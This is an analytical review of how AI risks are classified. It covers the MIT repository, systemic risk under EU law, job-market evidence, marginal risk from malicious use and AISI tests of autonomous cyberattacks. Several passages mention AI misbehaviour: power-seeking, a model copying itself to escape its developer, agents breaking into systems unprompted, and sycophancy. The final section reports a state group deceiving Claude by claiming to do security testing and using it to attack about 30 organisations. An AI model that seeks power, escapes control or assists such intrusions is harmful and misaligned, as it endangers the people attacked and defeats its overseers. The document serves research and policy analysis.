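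The supplement to Slattery and colleagues shows that most published descriptions in that subdomain have similar codes. Coders named AI as the cause in 87% of them and placed the risk after deployment in 75%. Intent was less clear. Coders marked 58% as unintentional and 32% as "other", the latter because many writers say that models produce false statements without mentioning a goal.

A different description of the same injury can change every answer:

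| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a wrong answer | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
| Patients trust chatbots more than they should | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |
| A developer trains the chatbot on outdated drug guidance | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| A seller has the chatbot recommend useless pills for profit | Human | Intentional | After deployment |

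All four descriptions could be true at once. Trained coders also found such cases difficult. In descriptions of overreliance and unsafe use, they attributed the risk to humans in 45% of cases, to AI in 23% and to "other", which includes interactions between the two, in 32%. The codes therefore apply to descriptions of an injury, and one injury can have several descriptions. Each description suggests a different remedy: a more accurate model, better warnings, fresher data or action against fraud.

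The three questions don't cover whether the harm has ever happened. Weidinger and co-workers marked material harm from bad medical or legal information as "observed", but the MIT team did not include that label in either of its taxonomies. To find the theoretical risks in the repository, a reader would need to add a fourth question about evidence. This is fairly easy in a faceted scheme because the existing codes can stay as they are.

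### Building from dimensions

Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI Standards Lab, used more questions on fewer risks. The method has precedents in psychiatry, where a patient's condition may vary along several scales and fit no single diagnosis neatly. Chin chose seven dimensions, partly from earlier work:

| Dimension | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is the harm deliberate? | Intentional; unintentional |
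| Competency | Does the model succeed at something unwanted or fail at something wanted? | Competent; incompetent |
| Entity | Who acts? | Humans; AI; both |
| Polarity | Does one AI system cause the harm, or do several interact? | Single-agent; multi-agent |
| Linearity | Is the chain of events simple, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Linear; non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spread to third parties? | Internalised; externalised |
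| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order; second-order |

The values are meant to help people choose safeguards. For example, a company that worries about intentional harm can check its customers' identities, and one that worries about multi-agent harm can map how its systems interact. If several risks share a value, the same safeguard may help against all of them.

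These dimensions allow 192 combinations, but Chin did not work through them all. The paper covers six catastrophic risks from the existing literature:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental damage
- geopolitical conflict

Chin chose the first three because leading AI companies already test for the relevant capabilities. The others had distinct combinations of values, and writers increasingly regard them as credible catastrophic threats. The choice of risks therefore still depended on expert judgement.

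Weapons and cyber offence have the same values on six dimensions and differ only on entity, because an AI system could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Yet a laboratory safety officer and a network engineer would take very different measures against them. In another example, from Chin, AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state has dimensions similar to those of weapons risk but arises in a very different way.

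Chin therefore added a pathway for each risk, which sets out the steps from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that performs many tasks well. The pathway runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become more capable, and businesses use them widely.
2. The systems displace people from jobs that pay enough to live on.
3. People can no longer afford basic necessities.
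4. They lose their autonomy in an economy that AI dominates.

A pathway helps people decide where to intervene. When the first step is the development of capable AI, few people would want to block it, because capable AI is also useful. Chin concludes that most safeguards have to come later, in how society adopts AI and how it meets people's needs. In the biological weapons pathway, by contrast, developers can act at the start by limiting what a tool for designing organisms can do.

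Writing out the steps also makes them easier to dispute. An economist might accept the first two and reject the third, because governments could tax the profits from AI and support people who lose their jobs. Chin gives no probabilities. If each of the last three steps had a 50% chance of following the one before it, the chance of going from wide use to lost autonomy by this route would be 12.5%. At 90% each, it would be about 73%. The diagram is consistent with either figure, and people might also lose autonomy by some other route.

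Chin compares gradual loss of control with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash shows how years of gradual automation can end in a sudden failure. But the market recovered and nobody lost their autonomy, so the crash is weaker evidence for the rest of the pathway to loss of control.

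### How well do the taxonomies pass?

A good taxonomy should be exclusive, with only one place for each risk, and exhaustive, with a place for every relevant risk. It should also be extendable and useful, and different coders should classify the same risk in the same way. Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies allow overlaps to be comprehensive, while others stay simple and omit some risks.

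The categories in the MIT causal taxonomy are mutually exclusive because coders give each risk exactly one answer to each question. This works partly because they code mixed and unclear cases as "other", which accounts for between 20% and 30% of the answers. The domains, however, overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could count as misinformation or as misuse, so coders had to choose the closer fit.

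Researchers have tested exhaustiveness more directly by comparing existing taxonomies with the repository's combined list. When the repository first came out, MIT CSAIL reported that even the most thorough taxonomy missed about 30% of the risks. In the 2026 version, the broadest document covered 20 of the 24 subdomains. The combined list is an imperfect standard, however, because it comes from the same literature and only from documents in English.

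The repository is harder to judge by this test. Its builders revised the categories until the risks fitted, so a good fit with those same risks proves little, and later additions are better evidence. The supplement describes the revisions on the first 777 risks, and the database has more than doubled since then. Only one subdomain in the published version is missing from those drafts. It covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. In one experiment, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, though they all had the goal of clearing it. The addition of only one subdomain for almost a thousand new entries suggests that the domains are fairly complete, at least for the risks people write about.

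The same history shows that the taxonomy can be extended. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's team planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to add documents and revise definitions every quarter during 2025. The team now describes a review twice a year and promises to say on its website if it stops updating the database. Few other taxonomies have a stated revision procedure. China's standards committee and the International AI Safety Report have both changed their categories between editions, but a reader can't predict when the categories will change again or by what rule.

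There is some evidence that the categories are useful. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how researchers from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by risk and several other criteria. The initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain. The initiative also says that policymakers and companies around the world use its resources. This shows that people can work with the categories. Testing whether the categories improve decisions would require comparing similar organisations that assess their risks with and without them.

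Reliability is the most serious gap. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, with discussion where needed, and say they have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. Their two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial articles, but they were deciding which documents to include, not how to code risks. The expert-made schemes in the previous section seem to have had no such test either.

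The test would be fairly simple. Two people would code the same risks separately, and a statistician would correct their agreement for chance. If they assigned the three entity labels at random in the published proportions, they would still agree about 36% of the time (0.38² + 0.42² + 0.20²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Coders who agreed on 80% of the risks would score (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

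Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the paper's codes can also be unstable. Chin codes gradual loss of control as "variable" on both competency and order in the text, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also codes the reach of biological weapons as "internalised", although a pandemic would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with making the weapon. If one author can code the same risk differently on two of seven dimensions, separate coders would probably disagree at least as often.

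## What counts as a systemic risk?

Writers use "systemic" in three ways, and people classifying risks can agree on which ones are systemic only if they use the same meaning. Some use it for inherent risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, such as the model's tendency to invent facts. Others use it for societal systemic risks, which come from wide use across society and the economy. In EU law, "systemic risk" means large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, including both terrorism and accidents.

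An error can be an inherent risk without being a societal one. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with a child murder. The mistake came from the model and nobody intended it, so the risk is inherent. But Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that even serious errors of this kind may not be systemic if they remain exceptional. They would call such errors systemic if false statements became so common that people lost trust in the news, court evidence and other shared sources.

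### Risks that come from training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Bengio and colleagues note that this aim only partly matches what developers want the finished product to do, which is to provide accurate and helpful information. A model can predict text well and still invent facts, repeat prejudices or leak private data.

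Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a little-known painter was born. The training text contains thousands of sentences with a year after "was born in", so the model has learned to predict a year there. This painter's birth year may appear in the text only once, or never. A plausible year is still a good prediction, and the model can give it as fluently as it would give Picasso's. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which makes such guesses less common but doesn't eliminate them.

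Error rates depend heavily on the task. Hacker and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chelli and others, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucination rates of 40% and 29% when supplying references for systematic reviews. They also cite Magesh and others, who found rates of 17% and 33% for specialised legal research tools from two large publishers. These systems are now old, and larger, newer models tend to hallucinate less.

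Bias can arise in the same way. If "he" follows "the surgeon" more often than "she" does in the training text, a model that predicts this text accurately will repeat the pattern. More text brings in more of society's common prejudices. Many developers also train a model further on human ratings of its answers, which can either reduce a bias or add the raters' own. According to Hacker and colleagues, the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. Larger models with this extra training can show less open bias, but hidden bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Such a model might reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still make every nurse in its stories a woman.

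Leaks happen because the best way to predict some passages is to memorise them. Memorisation is most likely when a passage appears many times in the training data. If a person's phone number appears on hundreds of copied web pages, a user who types the words that come before it may get the number back. After training, it is hard to find everything a model has memorised.

Further training can also create new problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

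### How wide use can cause harm

The societal meaning comes from finance. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local bank failures set off further failures across the financial system. Hacker and colleagues quote a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, which contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. For AI, Hacker and colleagues suggest considering how much of society a harm reaches, whether it damages something people hold in common, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it can spread in ways that are hard to predict.

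Harm can spread through correlated failure, in which many services go wrong together because they rely on the same model. A qualified woman might apply to five employers, each using a screening tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the tools make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 5. Qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection each in both cases, but with a shared model the same people get all the rejections and may find no work at all.

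Real employers would probably fall somewhere in between, because they ask for different things and set up their tools differently. But Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can fail in similar ways, so the banks in OpenAI's example might make the same mistakes even if they consulted different models.

AI can change the labour market even if nothing fails. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could do or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. In most experiments at real workplaces, it raised productivity by 15% to 30%. If AI lets each translator at a ten-person agency produce 25% more, the agency needs eight translators if demand stays the same, ten if it grows by 25% and twelve if it grows by 50%. Economists who disagree about whether job losses will be large therefore often disagree about demand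 and whether new kinds of work will appear, as well as about how good AI will become.

The effect on employment and wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it does the expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment in that job tends to rise and wages to fall. If it does the beginners' tasks, the job requires more skill, and Bengio and colleagues report that wages then tend to rise while employment falls. The second pattern would be bad for young people, who often learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks.

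People can also become so dependent on AI that they lose skills. Three months after they started using AI, clinicians in one study were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A study of 666 people linked heavy use of AI tools to lower critical thinking scores, but the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike checking things may use AI more. Some dependence is emotional. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about a million people if 700 million use it each week.

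Loss of skills makes correlated failure more dangerous. A hospital can keep working when a model goes down if its doctors still practise without AI. If doctors at every hospital that uses the model have lost the skills to do so, the outage disrupts all of those hospitals at once.

Shared information can become less reliable through many small errors. A chatbot invents a detail, someone publishes it, and other applications repeat it. Models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so two people with opposite opinions may each become more certain. Once people know that realistic fakes are common, they have a reason to doubt true reports. AI also improves access to information, for instance by making medical topics easier to understand. Researchers don't yet have a good method for measuring the overall effect on society.

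### The evidence on jobs

Employment is easier to measure because employers keep payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could help with or do their tasks, and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

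They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the more exposed ones then had 89 and the less exposed ones had 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% lower than 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment happened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

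On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but these figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they don't belong in the same series.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. But several findings point towards AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work.

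There are also good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some differences between the occupations were visible before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample contains few very small firms and leaves out any firm that opened or closed during the period.

Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, based on national studies from Denmark and the United States. This is consistent with the Stanford results, because young workers in exposed occupations are only a small part of the workforce. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have also found that employers in the United States and Britain are recruiting fewer young workers for exposed jobs.

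Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to the earlier figure of 16%, disagree more directly. They accept that young people in these fields are having a hard time, but they call the AI diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which may have hurt some AI-exposed industries more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they adjust for exposure to the rate increases.

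Many of these studies share a weakness. Researchers often combine employment records with a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI, according to Brookings, a US think tank. But an occupation can be highly exposed even if few of its employers have bought AI tools. Better data on which firms use AI would help, though these firms may differ from the rest in other ways. For now, there is fairly good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

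### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most of these societal harms sound less severe than human extinction, and researchers have usually studied the two separately. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that these harms could also lead to an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills everyone or leaves humanity in a decline from which it can't recover.

The usual story of AI risk is the kind Kasirzadeh calls "decisive". In the standard thought experiment, people give a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it seeks power to achieve this. Power-seeking also worried OpenAI in the GPT-4 card. The damage starts with one system and spreads quickly because that system has access to factories, markets and power grids.

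In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society over the years. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived becomes a catastrophe. For example, a country with spare staff, stable finances and trusted news can cope with a long blackout, but after years of fraud, unemployment and disinformation, the same blackout might lead to riots that nobody can contain.

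Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and people can no longer tell real documents from fakes. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

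Critics could reply that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

It may also be impossible to track so many small effects and predict their sum. Kasirzadeh accepts this difficulty but sees it as a reason to build better monitoring and to test the idea in computer simulations. She leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work, but without a way to recognise them, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included Kasirzadeh, call the possibility that harms to individual autonomy could build up in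 this way "highly speculative".

The idea is still useful because it separates how severe a harm is from how suddenly it arrives. It also affects what governments should watch. Kasirzadeh suggests central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. Preventing an accumulative one would require many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, since no single harm would look alarming enough.

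Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also divide systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. Their accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentrated power and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. They define systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, which excludes deliberate attacks, whereas the EU includes them.

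### Systemic risk in EU law

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build products on a model.

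High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to do that many.

The legal term covers much of what other schemes call malicious use or malfunction. Recital 110, part of the introduction in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons, mentions intentional misuse, help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, focuses on such risks.

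The three meanings give different answers for the same events:

| Event | Inherent? | Societal? | Systemic in the EU sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a crime by one man | Yes | Not if such errors stay rare | Unlikely |
| Hundreds of firms screen applicants with the same biased model | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Firms hire fewer beginners because AI does their tasks | No | Yes | Unclear |
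| A terrorist uses a leading model to design a pathogen | No | No | Yes |
| A leading model copies itself and escapes its developer's control | Arguably | No | Yes |

### Thirteen categories from 86 documents

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, took the EU definition as their starting point and looked for systemic risks in academic writing. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents. After they had removed duplicates, 1,452 remained, and three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts. They checked 112 documents more closely and analysed 86. From these they drew up 13 categories of risk:

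| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests |
| Democracy | Weaker democratic processes and less trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Large-scale bias and inequality |
| Economy | Disruption of jobs, finance and the distribution of wealth |
| Environment | Pollution and effects on the climate |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms |
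| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale effects on how people communicate and learn what is true |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
| Power | Concentrated military, economic or political power |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and international instability |
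| Warfare | More effective, or more accident-prone, weapons of mass destruction |

They also listed 50 sources of risk, which are causes or contributing factors. Some concern the technology, such as misleading training data, opaque models and the ability to persuade people. Others concern human choices, such as races between developers, overreliance in critical sectors and access by terrorists. Several make harm harder to notice or to blame on anyone, for example when components from different companies interact. Algorithmic monoculture, the dominance of a few models, is the source of risk in the example of the five employers.

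Uuk and colleagues' table lists risks that academics have discussed. They did not judge whether any of the risks or sources was plausible, so they include both AI that can suffer and job losses but don't claim that the two are equally likely. The categories also overlap. Large-scale discrimination usually violates fundamental rights, and an arms race could belong under security or warfare.

The list is broad partly because the researchers searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as well as "systemic risk", so they were bound to find papers on loss of control. They described their reading of the 86 documents as a rapid review and planned a more thorough one. Many of the documents had not been peer-reviewed.

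The review concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than an explosion. This fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, but the review summarises what academics write and does not measure what AI does. It also treats the EU term as roughly equivalent to large-scale risk to society. The legal definition is narrower, because a risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

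### The dispute over "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues call this condition a conceptual error. Invented facts, discrimination and manipulation also occur in older and smaller models, and can do widespread damage. For example, people have used image models far from the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. A model might also stop being one of "the most advanced" when a rival releases a better one, even if just as many people use it and the risk hasn't changed.

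The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to deal with systemic risks, however old their technology is.

A lot depends on what exactly has to be specific to the advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- **The type of risk.** If types such as cyberattacks or disinformation must be specific to advanced models, very few qualify, because older models can contribute to them as well. This reading might exclude even biological terrorism, which lawmakers clearly meant to include.
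- **The level of risk.** A risk counts if its probability and severity together are significantly higher with advanced models. Older models may give a would-be weapon maker some help, but if the newest ones give much more, the risk is systemic.
- **The capability behind it.** A risk counts if it comes from something advanced models can do, such as producing text, even if older models can do it too. This would include invented facts and large-scale discrimination.

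Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but think the reading based on the level of risk fits the law best. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and lawmakers wrote in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The reading based on capabilities is harder to defend because the law measures high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if the term meant ordinary text production. The EU's AI Office also assumes in its guidelines that these capabilities are specific to the most advanced models.

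Even on the favoured reading, a risk that is equally high in old and new models doesn't count. Invented facts are a difficult case because newer models usually produce fewer of them, but people may trust newer models more. Suppose an old model gives wrong answers 40% of the time and users act on 10% of those wrong answers. Harmful mistakes then follow from 4% of its answers. If a new model is wrong 10% of the time but users act on half of its errors, the figure rises to 5%. Whether invented facts count as systemic would therefore depend on how people behave, and Hacker and colleagues see only limited grounds for including them.

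They think discrimination and environmental damage have a stronger claim to being systemic risks. More people use the most advanced models, so the same bias can affect more decisions. These models also tend to consume more energy and water. But the discrimination argument depends mainly on how many people use a model, so an older model could do as much harm if it were equally popular.

The required impact on the EU market raises a similar problem, because it could be read as a purely economic test, which would suit a banking crisis better than damage to democracy. Hacker and colleagues prefer to count fundamental rights as part of the market's legal order, and would eventually remove the market-impact requirement.

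There are good practical reasons to give extra duties only to the developers of certain models. A clear threshold is easier to apply, spares small companies, and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, but want lawmakers to use them to limit who has the duties, not to define systemic risk. The EU could then recognise that a popular older model poses a systemic risk and still exempt its developer from the heaviest obligations.

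## What counts as malicious use, and how much does a model add?

Malicious use means deliberately using a model to cause harm. This depends on intent, which can be hard to judge from a request alone. A bank's security engineer and a thief might both ask a model to look for weaknesses in the same software. Even when intent is clear, the model may have contributed little, because people committed fraud, broke into computers and made weapons long before AI could help them.

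### Where the category ends

Four cases at an imaginary bank show where the boundaries are:

| Case | Type |
|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails that seem to come from the bank | Malicious use |
| A hacker tricks the bank's own chatbot into revealing customers' details | Attack on an AI system |
| A clerk pastes customer records into a public chatbot to tidy them up | Careless use |
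| The bank replaces its call centre with a chatbot, and 300 people lose their jobs | Lawful use that does harm |

A hacker who attacks a bank's chatbot is as malicious as a fraudster who uses AI, but the hacker's target is the AI system itself. Bengio and colleagues discuss such attacks separately from the use of AI to attack others. The remedy also differs, because the bank has to secure its own chatbot. The two kinds of attack can still occur together, since an attacker who compromises an AI system that helps defend a company's network may then find it easier to break in.

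A clerk who causes harm unintentionally is not a malicious user, so staff training would help more than looking for criminals. If an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to, there is no malicious user either, so the case belongs under malfunctions.

The call centre is hard to separate from fraud by motive alone. The bank's managers know that people will lose their jobs, and they go ahead to save money. A fraudster also wants money, and may not want the victim to suffer. But a fraudster gains only if the victim loses, whereas the bank would save just as much if all 300 people found better jobs the next day.

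The law doesn't settle what counts as malicious use, because a use can be malicious before it is illegal. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes clear harm from sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) at a time when lawmakers in several places were still only proposing penalties.

### What the model supplies

Most lists of malicious uses include fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Many also include political manipulation. The model does a different part of the work in each:

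| Use | Who acts | What AI can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Scammers, alone or in groups | Cloned voices, fake video, convincing messages | Reaching a victim, getting past the bank's checks, collecting the money |
| Sexual deepfakes | Partners, classmates, strangers online, blackmailers | A realistic image or video | Very little, apart from sharing it or threatening to |
| Cyberattack | Individual hackers, criminal groups, states | Finding flaws, writing code, sorting stolen data | Choosing targets, getting past defenders, using what was stolen |
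| Biological and chemical weapons | Novices, trained scientists, states | Explanations, plans, help when something goes wrong | Materials, equipment, skilled laboratory work, use of the weapon |

Image and voice generators make most of the fakes, while language models write the messages and code. The last column shows why the same improvement in AI can matter a lot for one crime and little for another. A better image generator removes almost the only difficulty in making a sexual deepfake, whereas a would-be weapon maker who gets a better explanation of biology still has most of the work to do.

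### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Estimating it requires choosing a baseline to compare the model with.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Fraudsters in one country make 100,000 calls a year pretending to be a relative in trouble. 1% of the calls succeed, and the average victim loses £2,000, so the loss is £2 million. Then a company releases a voice-cloning model. Calls become cheaper and more convincing, so fraudsters make 200,000 of them and 1.5% succeed. The loss rises to £6 million.

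The model did not add £6 million, because £2 million of fraud existed already. The amount it added also depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Loss without the new model | Loss with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voice cloning | £2 million | £6 million | £4 million |
| An older cloning tool that fraudsters already use | £5 million | £6 million | £1 million |
| No voice cloning, but banks respond to the new model and prevent half the losses | £2 million | £3 million | £1 million |

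All three rows describe the same model. A company that wants to release it might prefer the second row, and a critic might prefer the first. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large change. If ten releases in a row each raise losses by 10%, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply losses by about 2.6.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for an assessment of this kind:

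1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They were writing about open models, whose internal numbers, or weights, anyone can download. The developer of an open model can't take it back or see how people use it. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. The gaps meant that these six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, but they stressed that the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

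They then applied the steps to two cases. For sexual deepfakes, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but now someone without expertise could produce them on a laptop or phone, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. For automatically finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use similar tools to find the flaws first. They were judging the models of February 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

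### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

There is good evidence that these harms happen, but poor evidence about how common they are. Scams with cloned voices or faces have led executives to transfer millions, according to Bengio and colleagues. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021 in the OECD's database.

Reported incidents are only a fraction of the total, and that fraction can change. Victims may keep quiet because they are embarrassed or afraid of further harm, and companies may not want to admit that someone fooled them. If 1,000 frauds happen each year and victims report 5%, a database could list 50. If victims start to report 10%, the count doubles to 100 without any extra fraud. More press interest in deepfakes could have a similar effect. The rising count therefore supports the claim that AI crime is growing, but it can't show how fast.

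Surveys avoid part of this problem because they reach people who never reported anything. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, since some victims don't know that the images exist. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but that figure doesn't measure how many videos there are. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls.

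It is harder to say how much AI adds to fraud. In one experiment, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Cloning therefore plausibly helps scammers, but the experiment did not test whether listeners would send money. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the lack of systematic data makes it difficult to assess how much AI has increased the overall risk.

For deepfakes, the marginal risk is easier to see because fewer steps remain between the model's output and the harm. Better detection would also do less to prevent that harm. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised as such from 10.7% to 21.6%. But a schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a sexual image of her is harmed even if they all know it is fake.

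### Cyberattacks

Some of the best controlled evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take people about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack by a model on a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed an attack on a second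 simulated network, which no model had done before.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, but AISI's other tests also show improvement. Those tests measure the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time an expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Results for the longest tasks are uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

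The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the model initial access, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A test of this kind measures what a model can do when asked. Evidence about what attackers actually do comes mostly from companies that watch for misuse. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

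Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours on a stage that needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. The operators had told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which is another example of how hard it can be to judge intent from a request.

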